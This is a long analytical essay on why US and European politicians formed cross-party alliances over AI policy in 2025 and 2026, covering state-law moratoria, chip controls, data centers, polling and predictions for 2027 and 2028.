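| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Lori Trahan for it; Chip Roy and the AFL-CIO both against it | Opponents: preemption of state laws | Supporters had the draft; opponents had no common alternative |
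| Control of frontier models, 2026 | Hawley, Steve Bannon, Nathaniel Moran | Companies judging their own models | No, they backed rival proposals |
| Delay of the EU's AI Act, 2026 | French liberals and Socialists, who abstained | The final text, for differing reasons | No |

It is not unusual for a Republican and a Democrat to sponsor a bill together. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Pereira, Preti and colleagues, 2026) examined which members signed on to the same bills from 1973 to 2025. Party mattered most in groups of a few dozen. As Congress polarized, mid-size groups became more partisan, but small ones stayed as mixed as before. A bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is therefore fairly ordinary, while one with 30 co-sponsors split evenly between the parties would be remarkable. The FRONTIER Act started with three sponsors from each party.

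Five explanations could account for the cases in the table. They overlap, but they predict different alliances and different areas of agreement within them.

### A second dimension of conflict

Political scientists often treat legislators as points on a map. Each vote offers two outcomes, which are also points, and a legislator usually prefers the nearer one, so a straight line across the map should largely separate the yes votes from the no votes. *Patterns of Congressional Voting* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1990) estimated members' positions from the recorded votes of every Congress from 1789 to 1985. One dimension, which roughly separates left from right on economics, accounted for most of the pattern. At times a weaker second dimension also mattered, as when race divided northern from southern Democrats in the mid-20th century.

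Trust in large technology companies may now be a second dimension, alongside economics. Suppose four legislators each have two invented scores, one for economics, from -1 (left) to 1 (right), and one for trust in these companies, from -1 (none) to 1 (complete). Each bill has a weight for each score. A legislator votes yes if their scores, multiplied by the weights and added together, total more than zero.

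| Legislator (economics, trust) | Tax cut (1, 0) | Moratorium on state AI laws (0.2, 1) | Both in one bill (2.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive (-0.9, -0.9) | -0.90, no | -1.08, no | -2.88, no |
| Business Democrat (-0.3, 0.5) | -0.30, no | 0.44, yes | -0.16, no |
| Populist Republican (0.6, -0.8) | 0.60, yes | -0.68, no | 0.52, yes |
| Free-market Republican (0.8, 0.7) | 0.80, yes | 0.86, yes | 2.46, yes |

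The tax cut divides the four by party because only economics counts. Economics counts for little on the moratorium, so the populist Republican votes with the progressive (0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.68). In the last column, the moratorium is part of a package in which the tax cut counts double, and the four divide by party again. Something like this may have happened in May 2025, when populist Republicans in the House voted for a budget bill that contained the moratorium, though at least one of them had not noticed the clause.

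If trust in technology firms is the dividing line on AI, people who distrust the companies should keep allying across party lines, and so should people who trust them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two such coalitions. Progressives and populist Republicans would halt data centers, pause AI development and perhaps tax AI companies heavily. "Pragmatic" members of both parties would make data centers pay their share of electricity costs, fund safety research and speed up the use of AI in hospitals and schools. The center, which promotes innovation, prefers the second approach.

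In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders drew a similar map with two dividing lines, one between Democrats and Republicans and one within each party between supporters and opponents of AI. He found that the opponents in each party talk alike about corporate power and lost jobs but want different remedies. For example, Khan's antitrust enforcement targeted mergers, while Hawley has concentrated on the legal immunity of online platforms and on banning TikTok.

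Saunders calls his map a heuristic, and some of his placements show how much a single line leaves out. He puts Alex Bores among the Democrats who favor AI, partly because of a bill to share AI profits with the public. Yet the industry's largest super PAC network campaigned to defeat Bores, who sponsored New York's safety law. The map also describes politicians and donors, not voters. Most voters would oppose a data center near them, so that issue does not split them into two comparable camps.

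The second dimension explains Hawley's vote against the moratorium and his bill with Mark Warner on job losses. It doesn't explain positions on open weights, because Hawley, Vance and Khan all distrusted large technology companies but disagreed about publishing models. It also doesn't explain positions on chips. The American Conservative points out that the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, think tanks otherwise friendly to AI, oppose the chip sales to China that David Sacks supports.

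Surveillance adds another complication. Axios reported that Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia were working with Democrats to limit AI surveillance by both government and industry. A libertarian can trust Google and still object to police buying people's data from a broker. Adding dimensions for China and distrust of government is possible, but a map with enough dimensions would fit any set of votes without helping to predict them. Party alone explained most of the votes on SB 1047 in the California Assembly.

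### Both ends against the middle

A progressive and a conservative may also vote the same way for opposite reasons. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) gives an example from early 2019, when the House voted on a bill to avoid a government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it did not fund a border wall, and left-wing Democrats because it did not cut spending on migrant detention enough.

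Votes like that distort the results of the usual statistical methods, which assume that support for a bill rises or falls steadily from left to right. One widely used set of scores placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among the most conservative House Democrats because she often voted no with Republicans. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery instead divide each "no" into two hidden answers, a no from the left and a no from the right. They estimate the probability of each and add the two together, which allows support to peak in the middle and fall on both sides. Applied to 438 members and 846 votes in the 2019–2020 House, their method moved Ocasio-Cortez and her allies to the left end, where their public statements suggest they belong. Votes of this kind were common, though most votes followed the usual pattern.

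An example on a single line shows how this differs from a second dimension. Suppose positions run from -1, for very strict AI rules, to 1, for none, and members support any bill within 0.5 of their own position. A draft at 0 wins members at -0.3 and 0.4 but loses those at -0.9 and 0.8. If the sponsors move it to -0.4, they gain the member at -0.9 but lose the one at 0.4. No bill on this line can win both the member at -0.9 and the one at 0.8, because their positions are more than 1 apart.

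Under the second-dimension account, a change to a bill that pleases progressives should usually please populist Republicans too, because both want the companies to have less power. Their responses to amendments are therefore better evidence than their final votes. A long voting record would also help, because allies on a second dimension should sometimes vote together for a bill, while legislators at opposite ends of the left-right spectrum should unite mainly against one.

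The Great American AI Act is the closest American case to a moderate bill attacked from both sides. Unions opposed its preemption clause, and the trade group NetChoice objected to its audits. According to Roll Call, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted preemption but looked to a committee chairman for a bill rather than to Jay Obernolte, the draft's Republican sponsor. The sponsors' later retreat on preemption also fits this pattern, because it answered critics on the left but went against the industry's interests.

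If members compared the draft only with existing law, those who want strict rules would normally support it, because they should prefer moderate rules to none. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery think members sometimes reject a step in their own direction because it is too small. House Democrats also had a practical reason to reject the draft in June 2026, since they hoped to win the election and then write their own bill.

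Opponents of the 2025 moratorium had different reasons. Ed Markey and Hawley both wanted more regulation of AI companies, so their agreement fits the second-dimension account. Rand Paul and the Texas state senator Angela Paxton wanted light regulation and objected to the federal government deciding the matter. The European vote in June 2026 is easier to classify, since The Left thought the deal deregulated too much and the far right thought it deregulated too little.

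The two explanations may be hard to separate statistically, even with more votes. In a test with 100 simulated legislators and 400 votes, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's method did not mistake an ordinary second dimension for the two ends voting together. They warn that it could if the second dimension were related to how extreme members are. Distrust of technology companies may well be strongest among progressives and the populist right, which would create that problem.

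### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation based on profit in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. He had earlier reviewed proposed federal rules and was surprised that industries sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers did so because the laws shut down their legal competitors.

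Applied to AI, the explanation predicts that a rule will do best when it serves both a widely accepted public purpose and an organized group's financial interest. The purpose's supporters and the group that profits need not coordinate or even like each other. The explanation also predicts that the rule's details will favor the group that profits, because it has the money and the motive to work on the wording.

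Chip controls fit this explanation well, because the hawks and the AI safety camp gave public reasons for withholding chips from China, while Anthropic stood to gain if its Chinese competitors were short of computing power. Cloud companies also stood to gain, since each of the two main chip bills included something that would benefit them.

The Teamsters' campaign for a human operator in every driverless truck also fits Yandle's theory well, except that the union itself argues both that the rule would protect people on the road and that it would protect drivers' jobs. Yandle included labor from the start, writing that both industry and unions want protection from competition and technological change.

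SB 1047 is harder to explain this way. Critics have long accused the largest developers of wanting rules that shut out smaller rivals, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. A defender of the theory could reply that the bill exempted nearly all startups and so gave the large companies no advantage over them. But a theory is difficult to refute if it explains corporate support by a hidden advantage and corporate opposition by the lack of one. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his idea "crude" and noted that scholars had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement.

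This explanation fails more clearly for the votes on data centers. Residents had moral and practical objections, but it is hard to name a business that profited from most of the industry's 40 local defeats. The money and organized commercial interests were largely on the losing side.

*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later George Washington University working paper on the theory, found that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically from one administration to another. This helps explain why the Trump administration spared state child safety laws but challenged Colorado's law on discrimination by AI. Both protected people from harm, but the administration accepted only the argument for child safety.

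People who profit from a rule may still sincerely support it, and the rule may still be good. Dario Amodei may be right about chips even though Anthropic would benefit.

### Parties as alliances of groups

Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *A Theory of Political Parties*, argue that interest groups and activists create parties to get policies that most voters would not ask for. They start with an example from earlier work on legislatures. Three legislators each have a bill that is worth 3 to its sponsor and leaves each of the others worse off by 1. Every bill loses two to one, so nobody gains. If two of the legislators agree to pass both their bills and block the third, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. A lasting agreement of this kind is a "long coalition," and Bawn and colleagues think parties are long coalitions of groups.

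An imaginary country illustrates the idea. Shepherds want a tariff on wool, teachers want new schools, the clergy want to restrict alcohol, and coffee growers want a four-lane highway. They agree on a presidential candidate who will give each group something, and the coffee growers settle for two lanes. Saloonkeepers then organize against the alcohol restrictions and win over the teachers and coffee growers, which produces a second party. After several elections, voters see free trade and public works as natural parts of one philosophy, though the two are linked only because certain groups made a deal.

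On this account, AI splits the parties because the groups inside them have not yet agreed on a deal over it. The Democratic alliance includes building trades unions, which want data centers, and nurses, who want to keep hospital software from overriding them. The AFL-CIO's convention set conditions for building data centers but did not include a moratorium, a compromise much like the two-lane highway. Among Republicans, the tech right and the populist right have not reached a comparable bargain.

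The theory also predicts that groups will fight hardest over nominations, because choosing a friendly candidate is easier than monitoring an independent one in office. The two largest AI super PAC networks each spent more on Bores's primary than on any general election race. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) links the midterm spending to political divisions within the AI industry itself.

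Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, reported in September that neither party had made the public backlash against technology companies its own issue. Democratic strategists thought the issue suited their party, but its leaders had done little with it beyond data centers. Their caution makes sense if acting sooner would offend donors or construction unions.

Other theories give politicians more independence. McCarty and Schickler (2018) contrast Bawn and colleagues' view, in which successful politicians are reliable agents of groups, with older theories that start from officeholders and their ambitions. Greg Abbott seems to fit the older theories better, since he turned against data centers in Texas only after voters did.

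The group theory depends on voters paying little attention, which is often a fair assumption about chip licenses or the wording of a preemption clause but was wrong about data centers. Residents of Piqua, Ohio, recalled their mayor over one. The theory also has trouble explaining super PAC networks that finance candidates of both parties, because a long coalition requires a group to choose a side. These networks may not have chosen yet, but the same explanation would fit a group that never chooses.

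### Governors against Washington, Congress against the president

Some officials objected to losing power that came with their office. Ted Cruz and Angela Paxton are both Texas Republicans, but Cruz, a U.S. senator, proposed the moratorium on state AI laws, and Paxton, a state legislator, opposed it. California Democrats divided in much the same way over SB 1047. Members of Congress Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, while most Democrats in the state legislature voted for the state to do it.

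The 17 Republican governors who signed the letter against the moratorium praised Trump's goals for AI, so their institutional position explains the letter better than hostility to technology does. It also explains how people with incompatible views could share an objection, since a governor who wants strict rules and one who wants hardly any can both insist on deciding for themselves.

Groups with no state authority of their own to defend make the same argument when it protects laws they value. Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC, a civil liberties group, had contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025. EPIC makes constitutional arguments about who may override a state law, but it also wanted stronger safeguards than Colorado ended up with.

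The best evidence from Congress is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let lawmakers review chip sales that Trump wants to control. A Republican-led committee approved it almost unanimously, although Trump's advisers opposed it. Concern about China was the main motive, so the vote does not show how many members would have defended Congress's powers without that concern.

This explanation will be harder to test after Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, because members who resist Trump will be defending both their party and their institution. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects many of the new members to want heavy regulation. He argues that the need to survive a veto gives them an opportunity to pass lighter rules instead.

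The office a politician holds is a weak guide to their opinion on data centers. The Center for Data Innovation names Maura Healey of Massachusetts and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan as Democratic governors who resisted blanket opposition to them. Both had jobs and investment to consider, but so did Kathy Hochul, who imposed a moratorium, and Ron DeSantis, who wanted to let towns refuse data centers. Congress left Trump's June interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI in place, although it gained nothing as an institution by doing so and many members disagreed with the way he acted. In parliaments abroad, the difference between governing and opposition parties was smaller than the difference between left and right.

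### What none of them explains

All five explanations start from interests, ideology or office, but some people changed sides because their beliefs about AI changed. Mike Rogers, for example, credited Amodei with convincing him of the need for a slowdown. Musk supported SB 1047 although it would have regulated his own company, and he had worried about AI for years before he joined the tech right. Supporters and opponents of chip sales disagree partly about how soon AI will transform military power, which is a forecast more than a preference. A politician who revises that forecast may have to change policies even if their values stay the same.

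The explanations also do little to account for timing. The American populist right distrusted technology companies before ChatGPT, and unions feared automation long before that. Positions on open weights shifted only after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, and positions on federal testing shifted only after Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, attributes the unusual alliances to a growing backlash against AI. The backlash gave politicians a reason to take a position but did not determine which one. Sanders and Bannon, for example, disagree over China.

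Perhaps the strangest agreement is between Sanders and Trump, who have both raised the idea of government stakes in AI companies. In June 2026 Sanders announced plans for a public fund that would take half of each major AI firm. Roll Call reported his justification, which was that the companies had built AI from the public's own writing, art and online comments. The government could use its shares and board seats to block harmful decisions, and the fund could pay dividends or support programs such as Medicare. Days later, Trump said he would soon discuss federal stakes with AI companies so that the public would become "a partner."

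Sanders and Trump are far apart on economics and on how far to trust these companies, and they were not opposing a moderate bill from opposite ends. A popular promise of money may have appealed to both, but Sanders wanted the votes that come with ownership to be used to stop the companies, while Trump spoke of sharing in their success. The American Conservative found both supporters and opponents of government stakes among the right's skeptics and among its enthusiasts, so views on the idea do not follow the Republican camps it describes either.

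## Whether the alliances will last

Race, abortion and the environment each divided the American parties internally before they set the parties against each other. AI may follow the same path. The politicians who crossed party lines on AI in 2025 and 2026 mostly did so before either party had a settled position. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, and both parties will have more reason to settle on a position.

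### How an issue becomes partisan

*Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson's study of race in American politics, describes the process. In 1964 a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act, and few voters had seen much difference between the parties on the subject. Politicians changed first, as the 1958 midterms replaced several northern Republican senators with liberal Democrats and the 1964 Republican presidential nominee, Barry Goldwater, opposed the act. Activists then joined the party whose leaders agreed with them. Voters noticed the difference later and took years to switch parties.

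David Karol found in *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009) that many politicians change their own positions instead of waiting for voters to replace them, usually to win or keep the support of an organized group. Republicans turned against abortion as they took in religious conservatives, and Democrats turned against free trade when unions did. On AI, each party still has organized supporters who want opposite things, so its politicians have no obvious position to move toward.

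Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same voters in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). When a campaign made an issue prominent, few voters switched to the candidate who agreed with them. More often, they learned their preferred candidate's position and adopted it. During the 2000 election, supporters of George W. Bush moved toward his plan to invest part of Social Security in the stock market. A Republican who now wants the government to test AI models might want it less after a Republican nominee attacks the idea.

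Such cues have more effect when a subject is complex and people know little about it, according to research summarized in *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to immigration. Party leaders should therefore find it easier to change people's opinions about export licenses than about a data center near their homes.

Jacobson and colleagues looked for the beginnings of this process in state legislatures, surveying 129 legislators in 44 states around the end of 2021 and studying debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identified four things that can divide the parties: how sponsors define the problem, how strict a remedy they propose, which groups take part, and which older policy area the bill becomes attached to. In Colorado, limits on facial recognition won support from both parties partly because sponsors presented them as an issue for schools as well as the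 police. Arguments about racial equity in hiring and insurance divided legislators.

They call some of the early agreement "pseudo-consensus." Republicans may have accepted disclosure rules because the rules required little and implied approval of the technology, while Democrats may have accepted them as a step toward something stricter. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that passed. But the warning applies well to the transparency laws of 2025 and 2026, because two parties can agree that a company should publish a safety plan and still disagree about whether the government should be able to reject it.

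### Three earlier alliances

| Vote | Democrats, for–against | Republicans, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, Senate, 1970 | None against | None against |
| Limits on greenhouse gases, House, 2009 | 211–44 | 8–168 |
| Ending bulk collection of phone records, House, 2013 | 111–83 | 94–134 |
| Warrants for searching Americans' messages, House, 2024 | 84–126 | 128–86 |
| Merger fees and state antitrust suits, House, 2022 | 203–16 | 39–168 |

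Environmental protection is the most worrying precedent for supporters of cross-party AI laws. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed the Clean Air Act of 1970 after the Senate passed it 73 to 0. As late as 1990, fewer than 40 members of Congress voted against the final version of a major update. By then environmental groups were mostly backing Democrats, while oil and coal companies were moving closer to Republicans. Voters divided along party lines later. In 1992, Pew surveys found that 93 percent of Democrats and 86 percent of Republicans wanted stricter environmental laws. Twenty years later, the Democratic figure was the same and the Republican one had fallen to 47 percent.

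As a political issue, AI resembles the environment in the 1970s because voters in both parties worry about the harm and like the general idea of rules. But oil and coal companies had broadly similar interests in avoiding regulation, whereas AI companies disagree about it and have funded candidates in both parties. That slows the sorting Karol describes. It would speed up if the companies that want rules came to fund mainly Democrats.

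The surveillance alliance lasted much longer. In July 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Justin Amash, a libertarian-leaning Republican, and John Conyers, a progressive Democrat, tried to end the program through an amendment to a defense spending bill. The Obama White House, the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House all opposed the amendment, and it failed 205 to 217. Two years later the group helped write a compromise that ended the bulk collection, which passed the House 338 to 88 and became law.

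In 2024 a similar alliance came within one vote of requiring warrants for searches of Americans' messages in a foreign intelligence database, with the House tied at 212. In 2013 most Democrats had voted to restrict surveillance and most Republicans had not. By 2024, after years of Republican anger at the FBI for investigating Trump's 2016 campaign, the parties had switched sides. Voters had moved even faster. In 2006, under Bush, 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats told pollsters that the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring was acceptable. In 2013, under Obama, 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats accepted its tracking of phone records. The two questions were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain why the parties moved in opposite directions.

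The fight over surveillance, which set libertarians and progressives against party leaders, is the closest match to the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws. The surveillance alliance lasted partly because the leaders of both parties defended the surveillance program in 2013, so neither party's voters heard their own leaders condemn it. That may soon stop being true of AI, because Democratic leaders will probably be promoting AI bills in 2027 that Trump opposes.

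Many of the people in the antitrust alliance also took part in the fights over AI. In 2021 the Senate confirmed Lina Khan to the Federal Trade Commission by 69 to 28, with 21 Republicans in favor. In 2022 the House passed the modest antitrust bill in the table with 39 Republican votes. In April 2025 Steve Bannon called Khan "one of the more important political figures in this country" and posed for a photograph with her. By November, according to Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025), she was helping lead the transition of Zohran Mamdani, the socialist mayor-elect of New York. Bannon was demanding that the government investigate whether Mamdani, a naturalized citizen, was in the country legally.

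Axios concluded that the alliance had fallen apart because conservatives' main complaint had lost its urgency. Conservative lawmakers had used antitrust mostly to complain about censorship, and technology companies then settled lawsuits with Trump and changed how they treated conservatives. Companies cannot so easily settle complaints about AI's effect on jobs or electricity bills by making peace with the White House. The conclusion was also too final, because distrust of the companies outlasted the antitrust remedy that Bannon and Khan had both supported. Ten months later, Bannon and Bernie Sanders were attacking AI companies from the same stage.

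### Are voters dividing by party?

Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found no party gap in general worry about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that result and also draws on a smaller March survey about trust in regulators. Gallup asked that spring whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

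More recent polls are less uniform. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives the results of an online poll of 1,007 likely voters the same month. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

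| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2025 | 51 percent | 50 percent | Anderson and Bishop |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI well, 2025 | 36 percent | 54 percent | Anderson and Bishop |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, 2025 | 88 percent | 79 percent | Gallup |
| Put safety before innovation, 2026 | 80 percent | 73 percent | *Trump and AI* |
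| Review advanced models before release, 2026 | 76 percent | 64 percent | Star-Telegram |
| AI is developing too fast, 2026 | 76 percent | 54 percent | Labow |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI, 2026 | 4 percent | 40 percent | *Trump and AI* |

Voters of both parties still want safety rules, and the partisan gaps on those questions are modest. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If Republicans made up about 30 percent of the sample, at least roughly half of them must have supported the standards, even if all the other 14 percent of respondents were Republicans. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails.

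The parties differ more about the pace of AI and the people in charge of it, and this gap seems to be widening. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2025, while the Republican share, which had been higher, fell by nine points after 2023. Democrats and Republicans also had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Republicans liked the companies more and Democrats had turned sharply against them, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026).

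Officials seem to have divided before voters did, as Carmines and Stimson would expect. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found in surveys from 2022 and 2023 that Republican local officials supported AI regulation less than Democratic ones did, both in general and on specific measures such as checking hiring software for bias. Ordinary Republicans had not followed them by late 2025. A poll from that time, described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, found that 58 percent of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI, with no divide between the parties.

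Neither party has yet convinced the public that it is better on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better equipped to handle it. Other September polls contradict each other. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena survey, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic one. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24 percent said "about the same" on AI regulation, the largest share for any issue.

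Republican voters are the most important group to watch. In the September poll of likely voters, only 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI and 42 percent were not sure, although 77 percent approved of his performance as president. Those who are unsure may follow him once they learn what he wants, or they may already know enough to have doubts.

There is little direct evidence on whether voters take their views on AI from their parties. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed Americans and Germans about four ways of moderating what AI systems produce, including for safety and to reduce bias. Supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens favored all four more than other voters did, which matches what politicians in those parties say. But this correlation doesn't show who influenced whom, because people who already want moderation may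 choose those parties.

An experiment can separate party loyalty from ideology. For *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope chose ten issues on which Trump had at some point taken both sides. They told some people that he held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard was his, especially those who knew little about politics. None of the issues was AI, but a researcher could easily repeat the test on it, since Trump has withdrawn models for security reasons and also called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax.

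### How large can a mixed coalition get?

Members of Congress can keep working across party lines after voters have divided by party, but they do so mostly in small groups. Pereira and colleagues measured this by comparing each bill's supporters with a random group from the same chamber, using a score that runs from -1 to 1. Zero means that about as many Democrats supported the bill as would be expected by chance, and higher scores mean that more did.

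House bills with a Democratic sponsor scored 0.13 when they had two to four supporters and 0.84 when they had 41 to 72. Republican bills followed the same pattern less strongly, from -0.17 for the smallest groups to about -0.50 for groups of 13 to 40. Very small groups cannot reach the extremes of the scale, but their scores were also far from the limits they could reach. The largest groups were more mixed again, partly because any group of 300 supporters has to include members of both parties.

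Cross-party support has declined most for bills with a few dozen cosponsors. These bills may serve as statements of one party's beliefs, which would give members of the other party little reason to sign on.

The FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors are therefore weak evidence of a lasting alliance. Forty sponsors, with at least ten from each party, would be stronger evidence. Members' past work with a bill's existing cosponsors was a better predictor of whether they would join than their past work with its sponsor. A bill that starts with several Republicans may thus attract more of them more easily, although shared committees or home states could also explain the pattern.

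Bills that end up with many supporters also tend to be introduced in the first months of a Congress, so sponsors of AI bills have until about the summer of 2027 to use that advantage. The study ends just before the main AI bills of 2025 and 2026, and signing on to a bill is easier than voting for it against a president's wishes. The study describes the usual obstacles well, but it cannot show whether AI is unusual enough to overcome them.

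### Signs after the midterms

Democrats will be able to hold investigations and set the agenda in both chambers. The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a frontier AI bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. The bill would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thought Trump might even sign it, because Trump hates losing and might replace the advisers who steered him toward the industry. He also expected the companies to soften their opposition because the next president might be a Democrat.

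Casey Newton, a technology journalist, was more cautious and drew a comparison with social media, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Politicians of both parties attacked social media for years after 2016, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation, and judges and juries ended up doing most of the regulating. That history is a reason to temper Hashim's optimism.

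Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Hashim used provisional counts of 56 Democratic senators and as many as 261 representatives. On those counts, an override would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and at least 29 in the House. Those numbers are within reach for chip export controls. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported in late November that a bill might get a veto-proof majority. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, predicted that "a number of Banking Committee Republicans" would join Elizabeth Warren in pressing Nvidia even if Trump resisted.

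Four House Republicans went further in a television interview taped on December 3. Don Bacon of Nebraska said his party had been badly hurt by acting as a rubber stamp, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). Michael McCaul of Texas expected the coming inquiry to be bipartisan, but said Democrats would want answers from the president while Republicans would want to repair the export control system. The House committee that approved the AI OVERWATCH Act had split the same way in January. Bacon and McCaul had both decided to retire, which made it easier for them to speak freely and means neither will vote in the next Congress.

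Other independent Republicans are leaving too, including Susan Collins, who co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, and Thomas Massie. The wave may thus have an effect like 1958's, when Democrats gained seats partly by defeating the Republicans whose views were closest to theirs. The new House caucus on AI safety, founded by two Democrats and one Republican, could replace some of what Congress is losing. But earlier research cited by Pereira and colleagues found that caucuses tend to reinforce party lines, so its membership will matter more than its founding statement.

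The 2028 presidential nominations will probably do the most to settle where each party stands on AI. Among Republicans often mentioned as candidates, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Josh Hawley wants federal testing of models, and Ron DeSantis wants towns to be able to refuse data centers. Among Democrats, Gavin Newsom has both vetoed and signed AI safety laws, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt data center construction nationwide.

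A race between Vance and a strong critic of the AI industry would give voters clearly opposed positions to follow, and the gap between the parties would probably grow quickly. If Republicans chose Hawley instead, the two nominees might compete to seem tougher on AI companies, and the issue could become important without dividing the parties.

### Predictions

The alliance over chips looks the most durable, because Republican hostility to China predates the dispute and does not depend on what Trump thinks of AI. Local opposition to data centers should also last, since residents can judge the effects without help from party leaders. Federal safety rules are the most likely to become partisan, because Democrats will control the text and Republicans who support it will be siding with them against the president. Disagreements within each party over open weights and state laws are more likely to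 prevent a national restriction than to produce one.

In the table, a vote counts as cross-party if at least a quarter of each party's voting members support the measure. The 2013 surveillance vote would have qualified easily, but the 2009 climate vote would not have.

| Policy area | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Neither chamber of Congress passes a ban on publishing the weights of American models | End of 2027 |
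| State AI laws | No federal law stops states from setting stricter safety rules for frontier developers than Washington does | End of 2027 |
| Chip sales to China | A law limiting sales of advanced AI chips takes effect, with most Republicans in each chamber voting for it | June 30, 2027 |
| Data centers | Opponents win at least three-quarters of the local ballot measures in counties that Trump carried in 2024 | November 2027 elections |
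| Jobs | At least one chamber passes, in a cross-party vote, a rule that large companies report AI's effects on their workforces | End of 2027 |
| Frontier models | The House passes a bill requiring government testing, but not in a cross-party vote | End of 2027 |
| Public opinion | The gap between Democrats and Republicans who say AI is developing too fast grows from 22 points to at least 30 in an AP-NORC poll | November 2028 election |
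| European Union | The next amendment to the AI Act passes with most center-right, Socialist and liberal members in favor | End of 2028 |
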